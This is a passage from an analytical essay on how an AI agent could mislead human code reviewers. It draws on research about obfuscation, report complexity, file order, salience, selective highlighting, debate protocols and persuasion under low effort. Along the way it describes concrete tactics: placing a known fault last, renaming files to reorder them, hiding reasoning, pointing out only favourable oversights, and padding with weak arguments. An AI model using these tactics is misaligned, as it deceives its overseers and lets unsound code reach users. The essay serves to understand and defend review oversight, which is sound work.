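Whether complexity informs or obfuscates can depend on the reader. A specialist would learn more from a formal proof that the two payments cannot interfere than from any summary, but most maintainers would learn nothing from it. One test is whether the most capable reader would learn just as much from a plainer version. If so, the extra difficulty is obfuscation. But an agent that sends the proof to a maintainer it knows can't follow it would pass this test and still leave her uninformed.

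Obfuscation and complexification are hard to tell apart in code, because code is both the thing under review and a description of what the program does. Suppose an agent replaces every meaningful variable name with a single letter. The program behaves as before, so for a user only the description is worse. But for a maintainer who has to extend the code, the code is the product, and the agent has made it more complicated.

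It can also be unclear whether a complication is necessary. An extra layer of code that supports several payment companies is useful if a second company is about to sign up, and a long explanation of it is then informative. If no second company ever signs up, the layer is needless complexity. The reviewer may have to judge the layer before anyone knows whether a second company will sign up.

### Truthful reports that are hard to read

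Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a report is complicated because its subject is complicated or because the complexity benefits its author. Jin and colleagues designed their experiment so that there was no honest reason to make a report complex.

In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to the sender. The sender could not misstate the number but chose how many figures the report would contain, from 1 to 20. The computer then generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and everyone knew this. The 294 subjects in the main sessions played both roles and learned the true number after every round.

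In theory, complicated reports should disappear. A sender with a 10 would report it plainly, so readers would conclude that a sender with a complicated report had at most a 9. The sender with a 9 would then report plainly too, and so on down to 1, where the choice between a plain and a complicated report makes no difference.

In practice, senders used more than five figures over half the time. When the secret number was 1 or 2, most chose the maximum of 20 figures, and when it was 9 or 10, most reported it as a single figure. For numbers in the middle, they used 15 or more figures about a third of the time, even in the second half of the session.

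Complexity helped senders because readers guessed too high. On average, guesses were 1.18 too high when the number was 1 and 0.94 too high when it was 2. Some of this error is unavoidable, since nobody can guess below 1, but readers of complicated reports also guessed too high when the number was in the middle of the range. By the paper's measure, readers did 30 to 33 percent worse than they would have if every report had revealed the number.

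Jin and colleagues consider two main explanations. A naive reader doesn't realise that complicated reports tend to hide low numbers. An overconfident reader may realise it, but trusts her own addition too much.

Suppose that the secret number is 7 in only 3 percent of complicated reports. A reader adds the figures correctly 80 percent of the time, and otherwise arrives at any number from 1 to 10 with equal probability. If her total is 7, the chance that the secret number is 7 is only 56 percent, because most reports contain other numbers and she sometimes gets 7 from them by mistake. A naive reader who thinks all ten numbers are equally likely would put the chance at 82 percent. A reader who knows the 3 percent figure but thinks she never makes mistakes would put it at 100 percent.

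After the last round, the experimenters asked subjects to estimate the average secret number behind the most complicated reports. Only 12.6 percent overestimated it. The average answer was 2.5, well below the true figure of 3.6, but the same subjects' guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. Most of them therefore seem to have known that a complicated report suggested a low number, but not to have acted on it. About a third of the 160 subjects who took an arithmetic test overestimated how many sums they had got right. When Jin and colleagues simulated the game, naivety at the measured rate did not reproduce the high guesses for middle numbers, but naivety and overconfidence together did. How much each contributed is still uncertain, because subjects stated their beliefs only at the end and earned nothing for accuracy.

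Feedback reduced readers' losses on complicated reports, compared with the best they could have done, from about 18 percent to about 13 percent over the session. But senders kept making their reports complicated when their numbers were low, and this kept working. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where senders could stay silent instead, repeated feedback did teach readers to treat silence as a bad sign.

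A code reviewer usually gets less feedback than these subjects did, because a fault may surface months later or never. If she works through a difficult change and concludes that it is sound, she is like the reader whose total was 7. Warning her that agents sometimes obfuscate would address naivety, but to correct for overconfidence she would also need to know how often she is wrong about difficult code.

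### Why good news can be complicated too

Company managers often have an honest reason to write complicated reports. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, model a manager who must report news and wants investors to value the company highly. Everyone can understand a simple report, but it leaves out detail, so it conveys the news only some of the time. A complicated, informative report always conveys the news, but only to expert investors. An obfuscated report looks the same to non-experts but conveys less to experts. Some managers have no choice about how they report, so investors can't be sure why a report is complicated.

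Suppose that half of investors are experts, that a simple report conveys the news 30 percent of the time, and that an obfuscated one conveys it to experts 30 percent of the time. An investor chosen at random then learns the news with probability 0.5 from the complicated, informative report, 0.3 from the simple one and 0.15 from the obfuscated one. If the news is that the company is worth 10 more than investors expected, their average valuation rises by 5, 3 or 1.5. If it is worth 10 less, the valuation falls by the same amounts. (This leaves out what investors infer from the choice of report.)

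A manager with very good news wants the largest possible reaction, so she writes a complicated, informative report. If the news is very bad, she wants the smallest possible reaction, so she obfuscates. If the news is moderately bad, she would also like to dampen the reaction, but she reports simply because experts can recognise obfuscation and would suspect much worse news.

Aghamolla and Smith prove that every equilibrium of their model has this form if the average investor learns more from the complicated, informative report than from the simple one. Under that condition, there is always an equilibrium in which simple reports are bad news on average and complicated ones are good news. A second equilibrium, in which the reverse is true, exists only when investors learn almost as much from the simple report as from the complicated one.

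They then looked for the pattern in 203,749 quarterly reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2019. They measured how good the news was by how the share price moved around the earnings announcement. They scored the reports with several measures of difficulty, including the fog index, which rises with sentence length and the number of syllables per word. The reports were hardest to read when the news was very good or very bad, and easier in between. The pattern was stronger in companies with more institutional investors, who are more likely to be experts.

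The differences are small, however. When Aghamolla and Smith sorted reports into ten groups by how good the news was, the average fog index ranged only from roughly 19.5 to 19.65. Unusual results may also come from unusual transactions, which are hard to describe whatever the manager intends. The pattern remained after Aghamolla and Smith controlled for the complexity of analysts' questions about the company, but they call their analysis exploratory.

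The model's result changes if few readers are experts. The average investor then learns more from a simple report than from a complicated one, so managers with good news report simply and only those with bad news choose complexity. The laboratory game is closer to this case, because no reader could learn anything extra from a complicated report.

As with length, a reviewer can therefore infer little about quality from complexity unless she knows how common it is in sound work. Suppose that 20 percent of changes are unsound. If 80 percent of the unsound changes and 40 percent of the sound ones have complicated descriptions, a complicated description raises the chance that a change is unsound to 33 percent. If the rates are swapped, it lowers the chance to 11 percent. A reviewer who can't follow a description could ask an expert whether a plainer version of the difficult parts would lose anything.

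The U-shape may not fully apply to approvals. A share price keeps rising as the news gets better, but an agent trying to get a change merged gains nothing by showing that the change is excellent rather than good enough.

Obfuscation can also affect how honest senders write. Aghamolla and Smith show that investors would have more information if managers could not obfuscate, partly because some managers avoid informative complexity for fear that non-experts will mistake it for obfuscation. Managers would lose nothing on average, since investors' valuations are right on average with or without obfuscation. In their numerical examples, making simple reports more informative leads managers to use them less, because those with moderately bad news switch to obfuscation.

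### One loss or six

A rule that requires clear reports deals with obfuscation, but Persson argues that it may lead to complexification. In her model, a seller can divide a product's value into any number of components, as long as the total stays the same, and the buyer can study only a few. One of her examples is a landlord who replaces a single rent with separate charges for maintenance, parking, the laundry room and moving in.

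Suppose a change is worth 5 to the reviewer if nothing goes wrong, but has an even chance of causing a loss of 6. Its expected value is 5 − 3 = 2, so she approves by default. She has time to study one item, and if the whole loss depends on one item, she studies that one. If she finds that the loss will occur, the change is worth −1, so she rejects it and gets 0. Otherwise she approves it and gets 5. On average she gets 2.5.

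Now suppose the agent replaces the single risk with six independent ones, each with an even chance of causing a loss of 1. The expected value is still 2. After studying one item, the reviewer values the change at 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5 if that item's loss will occur, and at 2.5 if it won't. She approves either way, so she has no reason to read, and her average payoff drops to 2. This happens even though every item is relevant and the agent has described each one clearly. Rejecting would become the better choice only if she studied at least five items and found a loss in five of them.

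Making the six losses independent keeps the arithmetic easy but also makes the change safer, because all six occur together only once in 64 times, whereas the single loss occurred half the time. In Persson's model the seller can't lower the risk like this, because the total must not change, but it can add components that offset each other. For example, it might turn a hidden charge of 6 into a fee of 56 and a rebate of 50. If fees and rebates vary widely between products, the buyer can't tell from either figure alone whether she is about to lose 6, and as many products are bad as before. Similarly, a fault in code can depend on how two files work together when neither looks wrong by itself.

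As with volume, the agent's incentive depends on what the reviewer does by default. If she rejected by default, the agent would want to gather the change's value into few enough components for her to study, and then explain them well.

### A flaw that nobody can find

A reviewer with enough time could study all six risks. But with some arguments, even the AI system that produced them can't identify which step is wrong. This is a problem for *debate*, a method for training AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly. Two systems argue about an answer, and a person decides who is right.

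*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a pull request. One system writes the change and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic objects to one step, which calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can check without reading the rest of the change.

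The method fails if the critic can't find the faulty step. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If it challenges a range, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones. The debate will almost certainly end at a range that contains no factor, so the judge sees a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

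This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. It only needs an argument in which the error could be anywhere.

One remedy is to make the author write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For a pull request, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would give up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

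### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate removes the need for the critic to find the flaw. The *prover* divides its claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It gains the size of the error if it is right and loses that amount if it is wrong. The two sides repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

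Suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that the estimator can establish this but not which range it is. It gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true, and it can still report that the number is not prime. If the prover picks a range at random and says that the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. To gain on average, it would have to identify the range that contains the factor.

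Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover can expect a positive payoff against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer all its own subclaims. The second guarantee protects against dishonest provers. For any prover, an estimator with comparable computing power exists that keeps the prover's average payoff close to a limit proportional to how often its answers are right. This holds even if the argument is unstable or neither side can answer the subclaims.

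*Stability* means that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would need serious flaws to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because the ten chances of error can add up. In code review, the prover can make its argument more stable by supplying many tests, so that the case for the change doesn't depend on any one of them.

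An honest prover may have the right answer but no stable argument for it. The protocol then rejects the answer, because it can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from a false one. Rejecting a correct answer is safer than accepting a false one, but it rules out some useful work.

The computation the estimator needs also grows eightfold with each subclaim added to a single step. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, so each step can have only a few. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With ρ equal to 4 and five levels of subclaims, the payoff is only 1/4,096, and the estimator's errors would have to be small enough not to outweigh it.

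The guarantees are mathematical and assume that human judgement is correct at the last step. They apply to training only if training brings both systems close to their best strategies. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the six authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof.

In ordinary debate, a critic that can't locate the flaw loses. In this protocol, the prover has to show that particular doubts are unreasonable, and the estimator wins if neither side can locate a flaw. A maintainer puts a similar burden on the author when she refuses to approve code because she can't follow it, even if she doesn't name a bug, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that she's right.

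### Persuasive selections of true facts

The dishonest debater in the prime-number example produces its argument easily, and the critic can't refute it. Persuading someone with a selection of true facts can instead be hard for the sender. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) considers a sender who has a list of facts and wants to raise a reader's belief in a claim above a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any selection of the facts would do this.

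Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a given selection works is quick, but if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can solve every case quickly. The problem is hard because each fact can change the meaning of the others. If a reviewer learns that an agent skipped a test, she will think less of the agent's change, until she also learns that the change removed the feature the test was for. With 40 facts, there are about a trillion possible selections.

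One reason people accept other people's explanations, even when all the facts are public, may be that a convincing explanation takes a lot of work to find but little to follow. But following it shows only that the selected facts are persuasive. The claim could still be false, and a different selection of equally true facts might have persuaded the reader of the opposite.

The theorem is about the hardest cases, and it applies to computers as well as people. The sender's choice is easy when each fact is a separate measurement and the reader cares only about the average, because the sender can report just the favourable facts. For example, an agent that has run 200 independent tests and may choose which results to show can pick the ones that passed.

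## Order, placement and salience

An agent that must report all 200 of its test results, plainly and without padding, can still decide where each one goes. *Order* is the sequence in which the reviewer sees the items. *Placement* is the part of the submission where an item appears, such as the headline, the body or an appendix. *Salience* is how much an item draws attention for reasons other than its importance, for example because it is in red or next to a very different number.

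Loewenstein and Wojtowicz distinguish *bottom-up* attention, an automatic response to what a thing looks or sounds like, from *top-down* attention, which depends on a person's goals, memories and beliefs. Salience works mainly through bottom-up attention, and it can affect people who know they should ignore it. In the Stroop task, people asked to name the colour of printed letters do much worse when the letters spell the name of a different colour.

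### A reviewer who stops partway

Suppose the reviewer starts at the top of a 20-item submission and, after each item, goes on to the next with probability 0.9. She reads item i with probability 0.9^(i − 1), which is 0.39 for the tenth item and 0.14 for the twentieth. On average, she reads 8.8 of the 20 items.

If one of the 20 items would make the reviewer reject the change, moving it from first place to last lowers her chance of seeing it from 100 percent to 14 percent. The agent would need a submission of 74 items to hide it equally well from a reviewer who checks ten items at random.

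The reviewer's default matters less here than it did for volume and complexity, because putting favourable items first helps the agent in either case. A reviewer who approves by default may stop before she reaches the bad news, and one who rejects by default is more likely to see the good news before she stops.

But order is also easier to counter. A reviewer who expects the bad news last can start at the end, so a sender can exploit order for long only if the order is unpredictable or the reviewer is unsuspecting. If she reads the items in random order, her chance of reading the bad one is (1 − 0.9^20)/(20 × 0.1) = 0.44, wherever the sender put it. She can't do better than that against a sender that places the bad item at random.

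### What shuffling costs

Random order works badly when the order carries information. If an agent's log shows that a test failed and that the agent then deleted it, the reviewer has reason to worry. If shuffling reversed those two entries, the reviewer might conclude that the agent removed an obsolete test and later ran into an unrelated failure.

Shuffling can also make the reviewer stop sooner. If unconnected items are harder to follow and her chance of continuing after each one falls from 0.9 to 0.8, each item's chance of being read drops from 0.44 to 0.25. An order based on risk would do much better, provided someone trustworthy chose it. If it reliably puts the material item among the first five and her chance of continuing stays at 0.9, she reads that item at least 66 percent of the time.

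A compromise is to keep the order but start at a random point and wrap around at the end. Every item then again has a 0.44 chance, and only one pair of neighbours is separated, though the reviewer may begin in the middle of an explanation.

Code review tools mostly list files in alphabetical order, which is predictable but has little to do with how a change works. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) report in *Does Order Matter?* that only 10.2 percent of the 1,355 developers in their earlier survey considered it the best order. More than half said it made them switch context more often, and 66 percent wanted tools that group dependent files or let them choose the order. The paper also cites a study by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6 percent of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to begin with the largest changes or the tests.

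### Headline and appendix

A reviewer reading a list moves from one item to the next without really deciding to. Opening an appendix is more of a decision, and what she has read so far affects whether she thinks it worthwhile.

Suppose a reviewer has the usual payoffs and a prior of 0.9 that a change is sound. An appendix shows whether it is sound, and reading the appendix takes effort worth 0.05. If she believes the change is sound with probability p, approving it without reading the appendix is worth 2p − 1, while approving it only if it is sound is worth p, so the appendix is worth 1 − p to her. At her prior of 0.9 that is 0.10, which is more than the effort of reading, so she reads the appendix every time and approves no unsound changes.

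Now the agent moves one line, the result of its main test, from the appendix to the headline. Five times in six the result is good and raises the reviewer's belief to 0.96; otherwise it is bad and lowers her belief to 0.6. After a good result, reading the appendix is worth only 0.04 to her, so she doesn't read it. Approvals rise from 90 to 93.3 in 100, and all the extra approvals are of unsound work.

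The headline is accurate, the appendix is still complete and the reviewer has made no mistake. Her benefit per change, after subtracting her effort, rises slightly from 0.850 to 0.858 because she reads less. The software's users bear the loss. An honest agent might well have moved the same line, since most reviewers would ask for a headline with the main test result.

### Contrast

The economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer have a theory of salience in which people give too much weight to whatever makes an option stand out from the alternatives. Gabaix groups it with models of proportional thinking because salience depends on the relative size of a difference. A common measure of how much an option stands out on an attribute is the gap between its value and the average across all options, divided by the sum of that value and the average.

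Suppose a program answers requests in 100 milliseconds and fails on 1 request in 100. A proposed change would cut the time to 80 milliseconds but raise failures to 2 in 100. The reviewer values each millisecond saved at 1 and each extra failure per hundred at −25. The change is worth 20 − 25 = −5, so she should reject it. Suppose also that she gives the less salient attribute only 70 percent of its proper weight.

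| Reliability reported as | Contrast on speed | Contrast on reliability | Value as it seems to her | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, 1 and 2 per 100 | 0.059 | 0.143 | 0.7 × 20 − 25 = −11 | Reject |
| Successes, 99 and 98 per 100 | 0.059 | 0.003 | 20 − 0.7 × 25 = 2.5 | Approve |

Both reports contain the same facts, but in the one that describes failures, the failures double, which stands out more than the gain in speed. In the one that describes successes, the successes barely change. Reviewers avoid this particular effect if they convert successes into failures before comparing them, or if their organisation requires failure rates. The theory normally takes the attributes as given, so applying it to two descriptions of one attribute extends it.

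A digit's position can also affect its salience. In a study included in Gabaix's survey, Busse, Lacetera and colleagues found that buyers at car auctions give too little attention to the digits after the first in a car's mileage. This would make a car with 79,900 miles look better than it should next to one with 80,100.

### File position in code review

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, studied whether the order of files affects code review. They first analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub and found that files nearer the top of the alphabetical list received more comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. This doesn't show that order was the cause, since files that come early in the alphabet may differ in other ways.

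In one experiment, 106 participants, most of them professional developers, used an online review tool to review a change to five short files. They didn't know that two of the files each contained a planted bug. One bug denied a discount to customers at a membership level that should have received it. The other was a missing "break" statement that doubled the cost of shipping to Britain. About half the participants saw the file with the discount bug first and the one with the shipping bug last. For the rest, these two files were swapped.

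| Bug | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues describe it as 64 percent lower odds of finding the bug, which corresponds to a fall of about 41 percent in the share of people who found it. The difference for the shipping bug was not significant, but an experiment with 106 people could easily miss an effect of nine percentage points.

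If the whole effect came from participants stopping before the last file, the chance of continuing after each file would be about 0.88 for the discount bug and 0.95 for the shipping bug, so the 0.9 in the stopping model is plausible for a short review. But stopping was probably not the only cause. The last file was on screen for 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 8.6 for the first, which suggests that many participants reached it but read it less closely.

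Nearly three quarters of participants said afterwards that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. By contrast, 63.9 percent of developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues were worried or unsure about missing bugs because of the default order. People may accept that order matters in general and still not notice its effect on a review they have just finished.

Any effect of file order on the quality of real software looks much smaller. *Does Order Matter?* follows files from 330,343 pull requests in 182 projects and counts a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7 percent of files in first position were buggy, compared with 61.5 percent of files in thirtieth. Even this small difference may not come from order, because only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and size was also related to the share of buggy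 files. The measure is also crude, since it labels more than half of all files as buggy.

In these projects, however, nobody chose alphabetical order to hide anything, so the worst files were spread over all positions. The experiment better indicates what a sender could gain by putting a known fault last. Fregnan and colleagues moved the files by renaming them, and an agent could do the same because it usually names the files it creates.

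### Finding one fault and missing the next

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another, an effect they call *satisfaction of search*. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard test. Readers examine a chest X-ray with a real abnormality and a copy with an artificial nodule added. The images are otherwise identical, so if readers do worse on the real abnormality when the nodule is there, the nodule must be the cause.

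The term "satisfaction of search" comes from the original explanation for why readers miss a second finding, which is that they are satisfied with the first and stop looking. Two other explanations are that readers start looking for more of what they have just found, and that the first finding uses up attention and memory they need for the second. Adamo and colleagues conclude that each of the three has some support but none explains everything.

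In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation with half-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each photograph had up to two faces, and participants had an average of 30 seconds per photograph to mark all they could find. Sixty people with no medical training found 58.3 percent of the hard-to-see faces when they appeared alone and 48.1 percent when a conspicuous face was also present. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5 and 50.0 percent, though that sample was less than half the size the researchers thought necessary.

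The untrained participants did stop early. They searched for 16.5 seconds when they missed a hard-to-see face that was alone, but for only 12.8 seconds when they found a conspicuous face and missed the hard-to-see one. Those who kept looking longer after finding a conspicuous face showed a smaller effect. With real X-rays, however, readers often look straight at the abnormality they miss. Adamo and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists had looked at about 90 percent of the abnormalities they missed. Shuffling or a random starting point can help a reviewer who stops too early, but not one who looks at a fault and fails to recognise it.

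Fregnan and colleagues' data show no sign of the same effect in code. If finding one bug did not affect the chance of finding the other, about 25 participants would be expected to find both, and 26 did. But neither bug was designed to be conspicuous, and the code change had only five files.

If a code reviewer stops searching after she finds one fault, the harm depends on what that fault is. If it is serious enough for her to reject the change, stopping does little harm, because she or someone else will have to review the next version. Stopping is more dangerous when the fault is conspicuous but trivial, such as a misspelled name. She reports it, the agent corrects it, and she approves the corrected version, feeling that she has done her job.

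Making things more visible does not reliably help reviewers. Radiologists missed more second abnormalities when an injected dye made suspicious areas stand out, perhaps because it drew their attention away from the rest of the image. Software that marked suspicious areas made no difference in the main study that Adamo and colleagues discuss. In laboratory searches, people did better when the first target disappeared after they found it. The equivalent for code would be to review the whole change again after the agent corrects the first fault, not just the correction.

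### Pointing out what the reviewer missed

An AI system can also use salience to help the reviewer, by pointing out something they overlooked. *Attribution and Persuasion*, by Li, Li and colleagues, distinguishes two reasons a person and an AI might disagree. They may have an *attention difference*, where the AI has noticed a feature the person missed, or a *comprehension difference*, where both have seen the same features but disagree about what they mean.

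The model has two features, only one of which matters to the decision, and neither side knows for certain which. Either side can miss a feature that is present, but neither ever reports one that is absent. Suppose a reviewer is about to reject a change because she sees no safeguard where she thinks it matters, and the AI recommends approval. If the AI shows her a safeguard in that place, she always changes her mind, however skilled she is. If it points to a safeguard somewhere else and argues that this is the place that matters, she changes her mind only if her confidence in her own judgement is low enough.

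For example, suppose the AI is right about which feature matters 80 percent of the time, both features are equally common, and the AI and the reviewer rarely miss anything. In a comprehension difference, a reviewer who is right about which feature matters 70 percent of the time will be 63 percent sure that the AI's recommendation is correct, so she follows it. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time will be only 31 percent sure, so she keeps to her own decision. If the AI instead shows this second reviewer a safeguard she had missed in the place they both consider decisive, she becomes 97 percent sure that its recommendation is correct.

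Li and colleagues suggest that this is why radiologists in an earlier study relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main task is to spot a nodule, than for breast cancer, where more depends on interpretation. The result holds only if the AI rarely or never reports features that are absent. It would reverse if both the human and the AI detected every feature that was present but sometimes reported ones that weren't.

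An AI that wants approval has a reason to hide its argument. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation has to consider that she may have missed something, and this can persuade her when the argument itself would not. Li and colleagues show that hiding the argument generally makes her decisions less accurate, unless she has another motive, such as wanting to look competent by overruling the AI. For the same reason, an AI gains by presenting a disagreement about interpretation as an oversight by the reviewer. "You missed the check on line 40" is more persuasive than "I think the check on line 40 is enough", even if the reviewer had read line 40 and found the check inadequate.

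An AI steers the reviewer when it chooses what to point out according to the decision it favours. Suppose a change has ten features in its favour and ten against it, and the reviewer notices seven of each. If the AI points out all six she missed, she has the full picture. If it points out only the three favourable ones, she knows of ten features in favour and seven against. Each pointer is true, easy to check and corrects a real oversight, but together they leave her with a less balanced picture than she had before. Li and colleagues' model excludes this case, because an AI that explains itself in the model reveals everything it saw.

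The reviewer cannot tell from a single pointer which kind of agent she is dealing with, but she might be able to tell from a long record. If an agent has pointed out fifty overlooked safeguards and no overlooked faults, either its work is remarkably good or it is steering her.

Even an impartial pointer may draw attention away from everything else, as the dye did. *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole image systematically before they focus on the main finding. In Li and colleagues' model, the person also makes an initial decision before she sees the AI's. A reviewer who does the same has at least searched once without the AI's help, and can then tell whether it is showing her something new or disputing what she already saw.

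## What distracted and tired readers accept

A reviewer can read every line of a submission and still think about it very little, perhaps because messages keep interrupting her or it is her fifteenth of the day. *Cognitive load* is the total demand on a person's limited mental resources at a given moment. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz define attention as the allocation of a resource that is scarce and "rivalrous", meaning that what one task uses is not available to another. A difficult change and a conversation at the next desk both add to the reviewer's load.

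In the rational models of attention, a reviewer who reads less closely learns less but gives what she has learned its proper weight. Psychologists who study persuasion describe a different error, in which people who can spare little effort often judge an argument by something easy to see, such as its length. Most of the experiments below distracted people or gave them a topic that didn't affect them. They didn't tire anyone, so applying their results to tired readers assumes that tiredness also works by making it harder to think.

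### Two theories of effort

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines *elaboration* as careful thinking about the information relevant to an issue. People who elaborate a lot take the *central route* and change their minds if the arguments are sound, while people who elaborate little take the *peripheral route* and rely on *cues*, such as an expert source or a large number of arguments. Elaboration varies continuously and depends on motivation and ability. A personal stake raises motivation, while distraction, a difficult text and a lack of background knowledge lower ability.

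Careful thinking requires both motivation and ability. Petty and Cacioppo point out that a highly motivated person who can't evaluate a message may have to rely on cues. A maintainer who cares a great deal about her project but is too distracted to follow the code could therefore approve a change because its description looks thorough.

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, now known as the *heuristic-systematic model*. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguishes systematic processing, in which people work through a message's arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply simple rules learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". The rules save effort but can lead to more mistakes. Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route is broader, because it also includes attitude changes that involve no rule, as when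 pleasant music makes people like a political candidate.

Some of these rules are reasonable. If good work usually comes with a longer explanation, length is evidence of quality. Suppose that 70 percent of changes are sound, and that the reviewer's loss from merging an unsound change is four times her gain from merging a sound one, so she approves a change only if she is at least 80 percent sure it is sound. When people write the descriptions, 70 percent of sound changes and 30 percent of unsound ones have long descriptions. A change with a long description then has an 84 percent chance of being sound. If she approves only those changes, her average gain per submitted change is 0.13 times her gain from merging a sound one.

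An agent can write a long description for every change. The reviewer then learns nothing from length, and she should reject everything unless she has better evidence. If she keeps approving changes with long descriptions, she approves everything and loses 0.5 per change.

### Longer versions of the same argument

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested whether length alone persuades people. They asked 120 students to list facts they knew about protecting the environment and things they had done to protect it. A week or two later, the students read an interview in which a graduate student gave three arguments against environmental protection. The arguments were either strong or weak, and each had a long version of about 160 words and a short version about half as long, with essentially the same information.

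The table shows the students' opinions after the interview on a scale from 1 (very favourable to protection) to 15 (very unfavourable), averaged across versions of the interview. Their average beforehand was 2.2, so higher numbers mean it persuaded them more.

| Facts and actions listed | Long version | Short version | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
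| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| More than 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Length had a significant effect only on the students who had listed least, and argument strength only on those who had listed most. But the effect of length did not differ significantly among the three groups, which had only about 40 people each. The experiment is moderate evidence that longer text persuades people who know little about a subject, and weaker evidence that knowledge protects against this effect.

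Students also rated the author as more of an expert when his arguments were long. In the group averages, this difference came mostly from the students who had listed the most, although Wood and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. So even readers whose opinions don't shift with length may think better of whoever wrote the longer text, and a reviewer could carry that impression over to the next submission.

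### More arguments

A sender can also add arguments rather than words. Chaiken had 183 students read either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as dividing the university year into three terms. The speaker had either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Some students had a reason to think about the topic because they expected to discuss it at a later session. The others expected to discuss a different topic.

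Students who expected to discuss the topic moved 3.0 points towards the speaker's position after six arguments and 1.3 after two. The other students moved 2.3 points after six and 1.5 after two, which was not a significant difference. The speaker's likability made no significant difference to students who expected a discussion, but the others moved 2.6 points for the likable speaker and 1.2 for the unlikable one. Again, direct comparisons of the two groups were not significant.

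A follow-up gave a clearer result by having 80 students read either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. Students who thought the proposal would take effect only years later moved 4.7 points toward the likable speaker's position and 2.2 toward the unlikable speaker's. The five arguments were slightly more persuasive among students who thought it would take effect soon, though that difference could be due to chance.

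In Chaiken's first experiment, the number of arguments mattered to students who had a reason to think. Petty and Cacioppo's *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984) found that it could also sway students who had no such reason. Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a compulsory examination before graduation. Some were told that it might begin the next year, others in ten years. The Japanese summary *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and number of arguments") reports that the number of arguments influenced students when the examination was ten years away, and the quality influenced them when the examination was a year away.

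The two findings are compatible because careful readers treat an additional argument as another reason to weigh, while careless readers take it as a sign that the case is solid. When the examination was a year away, adding strong arguments made the case more persuasive and adding weak ones made it less persuasive. Padding a submission with weak justifications should therefore help an agent if the reviewer skims and hurt it if the reviewer reads carefully.

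*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) also compared three arguments with nine, this time of moderate quality, and found no significant overall effect of number on anything it measured. It made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on the questions in their own final examination.

### Expert sources

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, presented students with the same kind of proposal, attributed either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The source's apparent expertise mattered more when the proposal would not affect the students, and the quality of the arguments mattered more when it would.

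Relying on the source can be reasonable. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that cues such as the source are evidence, just as arguments are, and that people reason from both in the same way. In their view, cues seem to be what lazy readers rely on because experimenters usually presented cues in a line or two and arguments in several paragraphs. But a source's record may be hard to assess, and an argument can be as short as "all tests pass". If they are right, an overloaded reviewer relies on whatever is easiest to take in, whether that is a cue or an argument.

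### Distraction

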